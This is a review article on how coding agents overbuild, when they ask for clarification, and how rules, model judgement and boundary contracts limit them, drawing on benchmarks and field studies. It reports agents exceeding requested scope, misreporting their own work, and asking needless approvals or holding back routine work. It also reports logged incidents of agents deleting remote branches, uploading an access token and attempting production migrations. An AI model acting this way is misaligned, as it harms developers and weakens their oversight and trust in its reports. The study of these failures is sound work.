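| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3.9% | 21.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.9% | 15.8% |

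With GLM-4.6, removing the statement raised the rate from 0 to 13 of the 76 tasks. The researchers' explanation is that a model with a written list of limits only has to compare each action with the text. Without the list, it has to work out from file names and other clues what the user would mind losing, and sometimes gets it wrong. The experiment measured the increase but not the model's reasoning.

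The size of the effect is also uncertain. In the main benchmark, where the wording, the files and other features varied at the same time, GLM-4.6 went out of scope in 14.4% of tasks without stated limits and 11.8% of tasks with them. A gap that small could easily be due to chance. When the researchers generated the paired tasks again, MiniMax's rate without stated limits was 6.6%, far below the original 21.1%. Stating the limits seems worthwhile because it takes one sentence, but the drop from 17.1% to 0.0% is probably close to the best case.

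These results concern unrequested actions, and they only partly apply to unrequested complexity. An agent that built the upload queue entirely from new files in the project wouldn't delete anything or read any passwords, so a list of forbidden actions like the benchmark's wouldn't catch it. The closest match is a group of 25 tasks about overreach with software packages, since both an over-eager agent and an over-engineering one might add a package. In a repeat of the benchmark, agents went out of scope on 20% of these tasks in Claude Code, 7% in Gemini CLI, 4% in Codex CLI and none in OpenHands. With so few tasks, the order could change in another run.

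In the removal study by Goel and colleagues, moving a model between Claude Code and Copilot CLI hardly changed how much unneeded code it wrote, which is a reason not to extend the result much further. The harness may therefore affect what an agent does around the code more than how much code it writes. The comparison didn't include OpenHands, the harness with the fewest unrequested actions, so it doesn't show whether OpenHands also leads to smaller designs.

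## What happens in everyday use

Records of real work show how often agents stop, what they stop for and what developers object to. Unlike benchmarks, where researchers choose what information to leave out, these records don't show which questions an agent should have asked.

### When Claude Code stops to ask

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines interactive Claude Code sessions from late 2025 and early 2026. Privacy rules prevented the researchers from reading the sessions, so they had Claude judge how complex each task was, why Claude Code had stopped and why users had interrupted. They checked these classifications against internal data where they could.

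In a sample of 500,000 sessions, Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Users also interrupted more on complex tasks, but their rate rose more slowly, and Claude stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it. The table gives the most common reasons, from 500,000 completed turns and 500,000 interruptions. (A turn is everything the agent does in response to one message.)

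| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why users interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply technical context or a correction | 32% |
| To get diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or excessive | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To get credentials or access | 12% | They wanted to do the next step themselves | 7% |
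| To get approval before acting | 11% | Their requirements had changed | 5% |

The 35% figure is the most relevant to decisions about complexity. Whether to handle failed uploads with a loop or a queue is a choice between approaches, a kind of question the main clarification benchmarks leave out. Claude evidently does consult people about such choices. But the figure is a share of Claude's stops, so it doesn't show how often Claude made a similar choice without stopping. Claude may also have presented some of these choices at the end of a turn, after it had already built something.

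### More questions, but not necessarily the right ones

Anthropic takes the higher rate on complex tasks as a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty. It warns against overstating this, since Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and features such as plan mode may affect how often it stops.

Claude could ask questions in a larger share of complex tasks and still ask about a smaller share of the decisions that developers want to make. Suppose a simple task involves one such decision and a complex task involves ten. If Claude asks one question in 2% of the simple tasks and one in 5% of the complex ones, its rate more than doubles, but the chance that it asks about any particular decision falls from 2% to 0.5%. To find out whether Claude stops at the right moments, researchers would need to know which decisions each developer wanted to make, and Anthropic's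 data don't include that.

In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), a study of agents that operate websites for simulated users, the agents asked more often on harder tasks, but only 24% of their 609 questions were about a requirement the user had left out. Another 53% were about something the user had already stated, and the rest had nothing to do with any requirement. These weren't coding tasks, and Claude Code may choose its questions better, but the result shows that asking more on hard tasks isn't evidence of good judgement about what to ask.

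The interruptions in Anthropic's data also suggest that Claude sometimes fails to ask questions it should. In about a third of them, users supplied technical context or corrections, and Claude could have obtained at least some of that information by asking.

### Experienced users approve more and interrupt more

People with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let it run without having to approve each action in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people who had used it around ten times. Anthropic attributes both changes to users moving from checking every step in advance to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

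This seems plausible, but Anthropic mentions other possible reasons. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more input, and the default settings at the time required newcomers to approve each action. The comparison also covers only people who have signed up since September 2025. Anyone who had reached 750 sessions by February was an unusually heavy user and may have worked differently from the start.

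The approval figures also date from before Anthropic made auto mode the usual default, so a session without manual approvals may no longer mean the user chose to work that way.

Watching Claude work is a weak check on design, as is approving each action, because the developer sees the queue only after Claude has chosen it.

### Who makes which decisions

A later study looks at decisions directly. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 interactive sessions by 235,000 people, from October 2025 to April 2026. A model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and sorted them into two kinds:

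- planning decisions, such as what to do, which approach to take and what counts as finished
- execution decisions, such as which files to change, what code to write and which commands to run.

Anthropic's study credited each decision to the user or to Claude. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. Anthropic summarises this as people deciding what to build and the agent deciding how.

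A choice about complexity can be hard to classify as planning or execution. Choosing between a loop and a queue means choosing an approach, so it should count as planning under Anthropic's definition. But if Claude starts building the queue without discussing it, the session may contain only a new file, a new table and an installation command. A classifier could reasonably record those as three execution decisions by Claude and never list the choice of a queue. Smaller additions, such as an extra option or a wrapper class, would probably count as execution because they are decisions about what code to write.

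The averages also give every decision the same weight. Suppose the developer decides to retry failed uploads, allow three attempts and show users the old error message, while Claude decides to build a queue. The developer has made 75% of the planning decisions, slightly more than average, but Claude has made the one that gives the team something new to maintain. So the 70% figure doesn't show that people usually decide how complex their software will be.

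Claude did more between messages when it made more of the decisions. It took about 16 actions per turn in sessions where it made over 80% of the planning decisions, and about eight in sessions where the user made over 80% of the execution decisions. It also took more actions for users who seemed expert in the task, averaging 12 per message compared with five for novices, so the people best able to judge a design also hand over more work at a time.

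Anthropic couldn't see what happened to the code after a session, and it acknowledges that its classifications are hard to validate. The study also excludes non-interactive use, which makes up a substantial share of activity and has nobody present to make decisions along the way.

### The same product in public records

Researchers outside Anthropic have found that Claude Code asks for clarification much less often than Anthropic reported. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from developers who had agreed to publish their logs. About 69% of the sessions were from Claude Code, which asked for clarification in only about 3% of turns, while users interrupted it in 4.5%. Anthropic had found the opposite, that Claude stops to ask more often than people interrupt it.

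The two studies may be counting different things. SWE-chat's example of a clarification is a call to AskUserQuestion, Claude Code's question tool. The dataset contains 8,601 such calls and about 229,000 user messages, or roughly four calls per 100 messages, which is close to the reported 3%. If the 3% mostly reflects tool calls, it misses questions Claude wrote as ordinary text, which Anthropic's method could include. The users also differ. SWE-chat covers early adopters working in public repositories, and about 16% of its sessions come from the company that makes the logging tool.

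The studies agree that agents ask more when there is more to decide. In SWE-chat, agents asked in 6.8% of turns where the user wanted code written or changed, and in 2.7% of turns where the user wanted an explanation or tests.

Users also pushed back after about 46% of turns, by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting a fault. This figure is not an error rate, because it includes cases where users changed their minds. The model that labelled the messages also agreed with human labels on whether a message was pushback only 79% of the time.

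Interruptions were especially common when Claude presented a plan. The tool that ends plan mode made up 0.1% of all tool calls, but it was the last call in 14.7% of interrupted turns. Some of these may be rejected plans that the logs record as interruptions. Either way, people often redirect an agent when they see its design before it writes the code, which fits the high rejection rate for plans in the previous section.

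In sessions where agents wrote some of the committed code, developers also deleted about 30% of the agents' lines before committing the changes. In 92 of 100 deletions checked, the deleted code did not reappear in any form. The deleted code could include unwanted features, failed attempts and temporary scripts. Baumann and colleagues didn't separate these, so the 30% is not an estimate of over-engineering.

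### What developers object to

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,574 real sessions, including some from an early release of SWE-chat, to find out what went wrong when developers objected. A model found 16,118 episodes in which a developer visibly corrected an agent or pushed back. Human reviewers checked a sample of these episodes and judged 93% to be genuine. An episode could have more than one label.

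| What the agent did | Share of episodes |
|---|---|
| Broke an explicit instruction or limit | 38.3% |
| Misread what the developer wanted | 27.0% |
| Misreported its own work | 22.6% |
| Wrote faulty code | 17.8% |
| Went beyond the request | 10.2% |

The agent went beyond the request about once every 12 or 13 sessions. Sometimes it treated a question as permission to change code. In other cases, it broadened a narrow task by adding infrastructure or changing the architecture. Building an unrequested upload queue would be an example.

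Over-engineering also appears under other labels. When one developer asked for a minimal database change to allow empty values in a column, the agent expanded it into a full migration workflow, which counted as breaking an instruction. In 2.4% of episodes, the cause was the agent's usual habits overriding an explicit limit, such as when it added checks for data the program had already validated. This group also includes problems unrelated to complexity, such as refusing to use a model the agent didn't recognise.

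A question might have helped most when the agent misread the request. In 44% of those episodes, the developer had left out something important and the agent made a plausible guess. One agent took "pagination" to mean endless scrolling when the developer wanted numbered pages. These cases make up about 12% of all episodes, slightly more than the share in which agents went beyond the request.

Tang and colleagues could count only objections that developers typed, so they missed cases where someone deleted an unneeded class without comment or never noticed it. These numbers therefore probably understate excess complexity more than they understate broken code, which people tend to notice when they run it. Between February 2025 and April 2026, developers pushed back less often per message. Of the remaining episodes, a smaller share involved overreach and a larger share involved agents breaking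 instructions.

Real sessions can also be replayed with other models. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Together*, turned 109 of 11,260 recorded sessions into repeatable tasks. A language model played the original user, with the same goals and similar reasons for stepping in. For each attempt, they calculated

$$\text{User Correction} = N_{\text{correction}} + 0.2\,N_{\text{nudge}},$$

where a correction says that the work is wrong or incomplete and a nudge only hints at it. One correction and two nudges would score 1.4. New requirements don't count.

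Among seven models working in the same harness, Claude Opus 4.8 solved 63% of the tasks with an average score of 1.38, while MiniMax-2.7 solved 40% with a score of 2.17. Models that solved more tasks generally needed less correction, with a correlation of −0.92 between pass rate and corrections.

That doesn't show that stronger models build less, because the score doesn't separate complaints about excess from complaints about bugs, and models that make fewer mistakes attract fewer corrections. The simulated user's concerns also come from the original session, so if the original agent built a loop and a new one builds a queue, the simulated user may have no reason to object. Wu and colleagues selected tasks with clear goals and say that their benchmark covers few ambiguous ones, where asking would matter most.

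### Why projects reject agents' pull requests

Few rejected pull requests come with a complaint about complexity. In *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected*, Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues (2026) read the discussions on 654 rejected pull requests, 109 from each of five coding agents and 109 from people.

| Main reason for rejection | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| No reason given | 69.0% | 62.4% |
| The project chose another solution | 9.2% | 15.6% |
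| Poor choice of design | 0.9% | 5.5% |
| Too large to review | 1.5% | 0% |
| More complex than warranted | 0.2% | 0% |

The last two rows account for nine of the agents' 545 pull requests, and for only about 5% of those with a stated reason. Seven of the eight that were too large came from Claude Code. The zeros for people mean little, because at the agents' rate only one or two of the 109 human pull requests would have been too large.

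*Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues, 2026) examined a sample of 600 rejected agent pull requests. Maintainers turned down 24 of them (4%) because the feature was unwanted or the changes were excessive or unnecessary. Another 38% were closed without meaningful human review, and 23% duplicated other work. Across more than 33,000 agent pull requests, unmerged ones also tended to be somewhat larger. This doesn't show that reviewers objected to their size, because larger changes have more ways to fail.

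These low percentages are weak evidence that agents rarely overbuild. Most rejections come with no explanation. Each study records only the main reason for a rejection, so an overcomplicated patch that also fails its tests may count as a test failure. Developers may also trim a patch before submitting it, or merge one that is more complicated than they would like. METR's reviewers, who had to give a reason for each rejection, cited poor quality far more often. Both samples also come from a dataset of pull requests by 2025 agents, so they provide little evidence about current models.

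### Why everyday use looks different from the laboratory

Much of the apparent conflict with benchmarks arises because the percentages measure different things. In most laboratory tests, researchers have removed something from the request, so there is always something to ask about. Many everyday requests, such as saving changes or explaining a function, need no question. Suppose one turn in ten has a gap worth asking about. If Claude asks in 3% of turns and every question addresses such a gap, it asks about 30% of the gaps. If only half of its questions do, it asks about 15%. Everyday rates and benchmark results are therefore compatible, but converting one into the other requires knowing how many real requests have important gaps.

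There is good evidence that differences between tasks partly explain how often agents ask questions. In Anthropic's data, Claude asks more on complex tasks, and in SWE-chat, agents ask more when writing code. Neither result shows that the extra questions are the right ones.

In experiments, wording also affects how often agents ask. On tasks in *PersonaCUABench* that required an action, agents asked in 78% of cases when the user wanted to review first and in 16% when the user told them to act. Most of the questions in the first group were only requests for confirmation. Stronger instructions also made some coding agents ask far more, as described earlier. It's less clear whether everyday prompts differ from benchmark prompts in ways that would explain the gap.

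Models differ in how often they ask, even on the same tasks. On one part of *PersonaCUABench*, GPT-6 Astra asked in 23% of cases and Claude Opus 5.5 in 12%, while no other model exceeded 5%. When Gulati and colleagues let agents choose when to ask on seven workplace tasks, GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, sometimes several times, while Claude asked far less often and never more than once per session. Any general claim that agents seldom ask therefore depends on which agents were tested. But differences between models can't explain much of the disagreement between Anthropic and SWE-chat, because both rates come from Claude Code.

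Product features such as the question tool, plan mode and auto mode are a plausible cause, but there is less direct evidence for them. Anthropic also says it trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous, so training and product features could both contribute. None of the field studies compared the same users and tasks with a feature switched on and off.

Real users can also make up for questions that agents don't ask. In many benchmarks, a wrong guess fails the task, whereas in a real session the developer can correct it in the next message. Each correction can lead to a new misunderstanding, a pattern Wang and colleagues call a "clarification spiral". But correcting the agent often seems to work well enough. In SWE-chat, a model gave 87.5% of sessions a success score of at least 50 out of 100 despite pushback from users, although the data leave out sessions whose work developers abandoned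 entirely.

Relying on developers to catch an agent's mistakes works best when the mistakes are visible. A developer who wanted numbered pages will notice endless scrolling immediately. But if an agent builds an unneeded upload queue and the uploads succeed, the developer may have no reason to object until someone has to maintain the queue.

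## Written rules, model judgement and human sign-off

An unneeded upload queue can work for months before anyone objects to it, so a team has to prevent it before the agent finishes. The team can write rules about what its agents may build, let the model judge each case, or have a person set the limits of a task before work starts. Companies that make coding agents publish advice on this and revise it with almost every new model.

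### Rules against building too much

Anthropic acknowledges that two of its models overbuilt. According to Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 tend to create extra files, add unnecessary abstractions and build in flexibility that nobody requested. Developers who see this can copy a sample instruction that limits the agent to changes the user requested or that are clearly necessary. It rules out

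- tidying the code around a bug fix, or making a simple feature configurable
- adding comments or documentation to code the agent didn't change
- handling errors that can't occur, though the agent should still check data from users and outside services
- writing helpers for one-time operations, or designing for hypothetical future requirements.

For the upload request, this instruction mostly gives the right result. It leads the agent to the loop and still allows a check for oversized files, since those come from users. But nobody requested the useful line that logs why each upload failed, and it isn't clearly necessary, so an agent that follows the instruction strictly would leave it out. The instruction also doesn't help an agent tell a hypothetical requirement from a real one that nobody mentioned. If uploads have to survive a restart but nobody has said so, the instruction supports the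 loop just as strongly.

Anthropic's sample prompts can also conflict with each other. The same guide has a prompt meant to stop agents from hard-coding answers to pass tests, which includes a request for code that is "robust, maintainable, and extendable". A developer who pastes in both prompts is telling the agent to write extendable code but not to design for the future.

Under the *Karpathy Guidelines*, the instruction file that grew out of Karpathy's complaint, an agent should state its assumptions, ask when it is uncertain, and present different readings of a request before choosing one. It should then write as little code as the task needs and leave unrelated code alone. In the uploads case, asking could reveal the fact that the agent can't get from a rule about simplicity. But uncertainty alone is a poor reason to ask, because the harm a wrong guess could do also matters. The file's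 popularity isn't evidence that it works, and Karpathy had already tried a few simple instructions of this kind, which hadn't solved the problem.

Written rules make the most sense for facts that the model can't learn any other way. Suppose a team avoids new dependencies because its security department takes a month to approve each one. The model can't infer this from the code, however good its judgement is. Someone can write the rule down once, and colleagues can read and correct it.

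Written rules can also change a model's habits. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* says that this model sometimes fixes nearby code, extends behaviour the task didn't mention, or commits more tests than a change warrants. Anthropic recommends telling the model to report such fixes and extensions without making them, to implement only the interpretation that the request and the code best support, and to keep roughly one focused test for each stated behaviour. It reports that this instruction "substantially" reduced unrequested additions and committed test code, with no measurable change in task success. This seems to be the comparison of results with and without a rule that public research on repositories lacks, but Anthropic gives no figures.

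### Rules that outlast their models

A rule written for a model that builds too much can make things worse with a model that holds back. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* advises developers to tell a coding agent who owns the code if it repeats existing code instead of merging it, or reports nearby problems without fixing them. The guide also covers agents that ask for unnecessary approvals or hold back routine work, which is nearly the opposite of the complaint about Opus 4.5 and 4.6.

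Suppose a developer moves to Fable 5.2 and keeps the old rule against helpers and surrounding cleanup. The application already has two retry loops, one for sending email and one for payments. The agent adds a third for uploads and mentions the duplication in its report. The patch is as small as possible, but the team must now maintain three copies of the same logic, and one shared function would have been simpler.

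OpenAI's advice has moved in a similar direction. Its *GPT-5.2 Prompting Guide* says the model benefits from explicit limits on scope and handles ambiguity better when the prompt covers clarification. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI recommends giving coding agents explicit instructions on reusing code, what counts as an acceptable result, and when to continue or ask for help. By September 2026, OpenAI was advising developers in *Rethinking skills and prompts for GPT-6 Astra* to review their standing instructions and avoid bloating the model's input.

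A Korean summary of that post, PyTorchKR's *OpenAI Codex 팀이 권하는 GPT-6 Astra 전환 준비* (2026), explains the problem. A developer adds a line urging the model to run the tests, or a ban because a model acted without permission. The line stays in the repository after the team switches models. The new model reads it with every request, along with all the others, and the lines start to conflict. One recommendation is to make the rules in AGENTS.md conditional. For example, "ask before adding a database table" would do less damage with a careful model than "always ask before you start".

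Even a rule about writing style can affect whether developers learn what an agent has assumed. Southern (2026) reports in *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra* that the model writes more concisely by default and that OpenAI suggests revisiting old "be concise" prompts. An already concise model given such a prompt could easily cut a sentence like "I assumed that uploads needn't survive a restart."

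Both companies also publish prompts to keep their models from stopping early. 新浪科技's *GPT-6.2 官方使用指南来了！8 段提示词，建议抄作业* (2026), a Chinese account of the GPT-6.2 guides, lists stopping halfway among the problems that OpenAI's sample prompts address. Anthropic offers similar text for Fable 5.2, which sometimes ends a long task with a list of remaining work or an offer to continue, especially at lower effort settings. These prompts address a real problem, but they also discourage models from stopping to ask, so a developer who adds one should check that the model still asks useful questions.

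### Removing most of the system prompt

In July 2026, Anthropic announced that it had removed over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for models such as Opus 5 and Fable 5, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations (*The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models*, 2026). Anthropic's staff had read records of their own sessions and found contradictory instructions within single requests, such as one to document code as appropriate and another to add no comments. Claude could usually work out what the user wanted, but this took more reasoning.

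The old prompt told Claude to write no comments by default and never more than one short line. This was wrong for some very complex code and for users who like documentation. Anthropic accepted those errors because older models often wrote bad comments without such a rule. The new prompt tells Claude to match the surrounding code's amount of commenting, naming and idioms.

The same reasoning can apply to complexity. A rule against new infrastructure suits a small application, but it is wrong for a company where every other background job already goes through a queue, because a hand-written retry loop would be inconsistent with the rest. The strongest argument for relying on the model's judgement is that it can detect this from the surrounding code, while the person who wrote the rule may never have seen the project.

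Willison (2026) passes on similar advice to let Fable decide when to write tests, instead of restricting them to larger features. He then told Claude Code to use its judgement about when a cheaper model could do the coding. Claude saved a memory file about this, which turned the request into a standing instruction.

The 80% figure overstates how much Anthropic left to the model, because some instructions moved elsewhere. Guidance on code review and verification moved into "skills", which are instruction files that Claude loads when it needs them, and guidance on using tools moved into the tools' own descriptions. Anthropic doesn't say how much of the deleted text survives in these places. It also still recommends tight constraints in skills for highly important areas.

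"No measurable loss" also depends on what the evaluations measure, which Anthropic doesn't describe. If they mostly check whether code passes its tests, they would not detect most unneeded code, since the removal study found plenty of it in patches that passed. If the requests are complete, or nobody can answer questions, the evaluations also would not show any change in how well Claude asks them.

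These evaluations would probably miss rare accidents too. Suppose that deleting a rule doubled the chance that an agent destroys something valuable, from 1 in 2,000 tasks to 1 in 1,000. An evaluation of 500 tasks would have a 78% chance of showing no accidents with the rule and a 61% chance without it, so it would most likely show none in either case. Anthropic originally wrote some of its strictest guidance to prevent such accidents, including deleted files.

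In Anthropic's own result for Fable 5.1, adding a rule removed many unrequested additions and left task success unchanged. Removing a rule could presumably let such additions back in, also without changing task success. The July result is therefore good evidence that newer models can write working code without the deleted rules, but weak evidence about how much they build without them.

Accounts of what models do with more freedom are mixed. In *Claude Fable is relentlessly proactive*, Willison (2026) describes asking Fable 5 to look through a project's dependencies to find out why an unwanted scrollbar had appeared. Willison left the computer and returned to see the model open Firefox and go to the faulty dialog, then open Safari with a test page, though nobody had mentioned browser automation. This seems to have done no harm, and someone who wanted the bug explained might be delighted.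 But the request set no limit on how far to go, and the model decided that by itself.

Anthropic has internally logged more serious cases, in which agents deleted remote branches after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and attempted migrations on a production database. These incidents involved Opus 4.6 or earlier models, so they don't show how often current models overstep. The attempted migrations are uncomfortably close to what an agent would do to put an upload queue into service.

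### Rules that still call for judgement

Anthropic still provides some written rules for its newer models. Its *Prompting Claude Fable 5* warns that skills written for earlier models are often too prescriptive and can make the output worse. But it also includes a rule similar to the old one against over-engineering, for developers who see unrequested tidying at high effort settings. Under this rule, Fable 5 should do the simplest thing that works well, without extra features, premature abstractions or preparation for hypothetical requirements.

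Developers can also lower the effort setting. Product Compass' *Claude Fable 5 Prompting* reports five rounds of experiments in which every effort level solved the same problems with the same method, and the extra time at higher levels went on rechecking and caveats. If the same holds for larger coding tasks, a developer could avoid some of that extra work without writing a rule.

The guide's rule for when to ask the user depends almost entirely on judgement. The model should pause only for a destructive or irreversible action, "a real scope change", or input that only the user can provide.

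| What the agent is about to do | Irreversible? | A real scope change? | Input only the user has? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write the loop | No | No | Yes, if nothing in the code shows whether uploads must survive a restart |
| Write the queue's code | No | Unclear | Yes, for the same reason |
| Create the queue's table in production | Hard to undo once it holds people's files | Unclear | Yes, for the same reason |

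The scope column is unclear because "retry failed uploads" specifies a result but not a method. The queue is within scope if scope means only what the software should do, since it retries failed uploads. But if scope also covers what the team must maintain, a new table, a worker and a package go well beyond the instruction. A developer would probably take the second view, while an agent biased toward finishing the task could easily take the first.

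The condition also can't catch a solution that is too small. The loop doesn't change the scope on either reading, even when it loses inspection records. Only the last condition would prompt the right question, and only if the agent notices that it's missing a fact.

The wording for Fable 5.1 is better. Anthropic limits the work to the user's request or a plan the user has approved, and tells the model to make routine decisions itself but check in when different readings "would lead to materially different work". The loop and the queue are clearly different work, so an agent should check with the user regardless of which one it was leaning towards. However, under the same guide's instruction for limiting extras, the model should build the best-supported reading of an ambiguous task and state the assumption. An agent given both instructions could reasonably ask about the uploads or just build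 the loop.

For unattended runs, Anthropic reverses the default. Its suggested text for Fable 5 says that the user isn't watching, that asking permission will block the work, and that the model should go ahead with reversible actions that follow from the request. The model should continue until the work is done unless it needs input that only the user can give. This makes sense overnight, when a question about a variable name could waste eight hours. But the queue's code is also reversible until it reaches production, so these instructions don't keep the design small.

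Much of the text's effect comes from the statement that nobody is watching, according to Anthropic, which advises developers to keep that sentence as written. Anthropic also warns that the surrounding text can make Fable 5.1 less likely to ask about ambiguous requests. A developer who pastes all of it into everyday sessions to stop the model from asking "Shall I apply this?" is falsely telling the model that nobody is watching, and may also lose useful questions about what to build.

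Anthropic's most useful instruction for such runs is for questions that come up partway. The agent first does everything that doesn't depend on the answer. If a wrong guess would be unsafe or make the work useless, it then delivers what it has and ends with the question. Otherwise, it makes an assumption and states it. For profile pictures, the agent would build the loop and say so. For inspection records, it could write the size check and the failure log, then ask about restarts. Of the published instructions here, this comes closest to the value-of-asking rule, because the decision depends on how bad a mistake would be.

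### Limits set before the work starts

A developer's approval has an advantage that neither rules nor better models can match, because the developer may know what the uploads contain and their team will have to maintain whatever the agent builds. But it is hard to get the developer's decision early enough and in a form the agent can follow.

Eun, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Bounding Coding-Agent Autonomy in Software Maintenance*, propose a "boundary contract", a short file that says what the agent may do with each part of a project during one task. They were looking for something more specific than general instructions, and they cite research by Thibaud Gloaguen and colleagues in which files such as AGENTS.md generally didn't improve task success, although agents tended to follow them. A contract for the upload request might look like this:

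| Role | What the agent may do | In the upload task |
|---|---|---|
| Editable | Change it | The upload module |
| Inspect-only | Read it for information but leave it alone | The page that starts an upload |
| Required | Include it in the change | The upload tests |
| Protected | Leave it unchanged | The database structure and the list of dependencies |

This defines "a real scope change" in a way that software can check. An agent has to touch something protected to build the queue, and the harness could stop it there and ask the developer. The agent could still write the loop in any way.

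Eun and colleagues ran a pilot on 40 maintenance tasks in one company's repository of more than 2,900 Java and XML files. A Codex-based agent attempted each task once with a contract and once without. The researchers compared each patch with a record, prepared in advance, of the files and behaviour the task called for. A patch was strictly acceptable if it had all the required behaviour and tests, with no serious defects or signs that it might break something else.

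| | Without a contract | With a contract |
|---|---|---|
| Expected edits missing | 62 | 34 |
| Extra edits | 56 | 22 |
| Required behaviour implemented | 43% | 67% |
| Strictly acceptable patches | 9 of 40 | 18 of 40 |

Much of this improvement may come from telling the agent where to look. In 21 of the tasks, the attempts with and without a contract changed at least one of the same files, and acceptable patches rose from 7 to 11. In the other 19, the two attempts changed entirely different files, and acceptable patches rose from 2 to 7, which was more than half of the total gain. The reduction in extra edits is harder to explain this way, because it was larger in the 21 tasks with a shared file (from 29 to 9) than in the rest (from 27 to 13). This suggests that the contract also limited extra edits once the agent was working in the right place.

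The pilot is small, and with one attempt per task, chance could account for some of the difference. Eun and colleagues judged the patches by reading them and didn't run the full test suite. A language model drafted the assessments, and a person corrected them. The repository's tasks also followed recurring patterns, such as adding a field to a response, which makes it easier to predict which files should change than it would be for a new kind of request.

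The pilot also had no human sign-off. A second agent wrote the contracts from prepared notes about which files usually change together, and nothing blocked the coding agent from crossing a boundary. The results support setting limits in advance, but they don't show that people would set good ones. Some attempts failed because the contract was too narrow, and a tired developer could make the same mistake.

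Eun and colleagues leave open what an agent should do when it thinks a boundary is wrong. It could obey anyway, ask for an extension, or cross the boundary and record why. For a decision like the queue, asking for an extension seems best, because the developer gets one question, when the agent has found a reason to build something bigger. But the contract in the example would allow a loop that loses inspection records, because it limits which files the agent changes and doesn't mention restarts. A written requirement would have to cover restarts.

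For longer work, a plan can serve a similar purpose. OpenAI's *Using PLANS.md for multi-hour problem solving* describes written plans for Codex tasks that take a long time to research and design.

### What a person can usefully approve

Asking for approval too often makes each approval a less reliable check. Someone who has agreed to 50 harmless commands is likely to agree to the next without reading it. Suppose building the queue triggers five prompts, and only the ones for the package and the database table reveal the design. A developer who reads one prompt in four has a 44% chance of reading at least one of those two.

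The low rejection rate for permission prompts fits this explanation, but it could also mean that agents mostly request sensible things. In an interview published by Willison, a member of the Claude Code team recalls reading every permission prompt extremely carefully when the product was new, and frequently saying no. She says that each generation of models has let the team delegate more. Approvals would rise with either trust or fatigue, so we can't tell the two apart from approval rates alone. Either way, it seems sensible to focus a person's attention on a few decisions that are hard to reverse.

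Some people can't judge those decisions, however carefully they read. A designer who builds an application with an agent may not know whether a job queue is reasonable. If the agent asks for permission to add one, the designer will probably agree because refusing feels risky. The approval makes the design look as if someone had checked it.

In Anthropic's *A field guide to Claude Fable 5* (2026), Thariq Shihipar describes how he tells Claude how much he knows about a subject and asks it to find things he hasn't thought of. Showing someone several options isn't always enough. When Shihipar needed to correct the colours in a video, he first asked for a few variations to choose from, then realized he didn't know what good colour looked like and asked Claude to teach him instead.

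Shihipar also has Claude interview him one question at a time, starting with questions whose answers would change the architecture. The plan that follows begins with the decisions he is most likely to alter, such as changes to the data model, and ends with routine refactoring. Both habits would reveal the upload question. The designer can't assess a queue but can say whether a customer would be upset if a file disappeared when the application closed. People can approve consequences like that without understanding the design, and the agent can then choose the simplest design that produces them.

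Shihipar tells Claude to handle surprises during the work by choosing the conservative option, recording the change of plan and carrying on. "Conservative" is ambiguous here because the loop is the cautious choice for the codebase, while the queue is the cautious choice for the files. A developer would have to say whether the codebase or the files matter more.

After a long session, Shihipar has Claude explain the changes and set a quiz on them, and merges the code only after getting every answer right. This takes more effort than clicking "approve", but it helps the person understand what the agent built. However, the agent that wrote the code also writes the explanation and the quiz. If it built a queue without considering a loop, someone could answer every question about the queue correctly without learning that a ten-line loop might have been enough.
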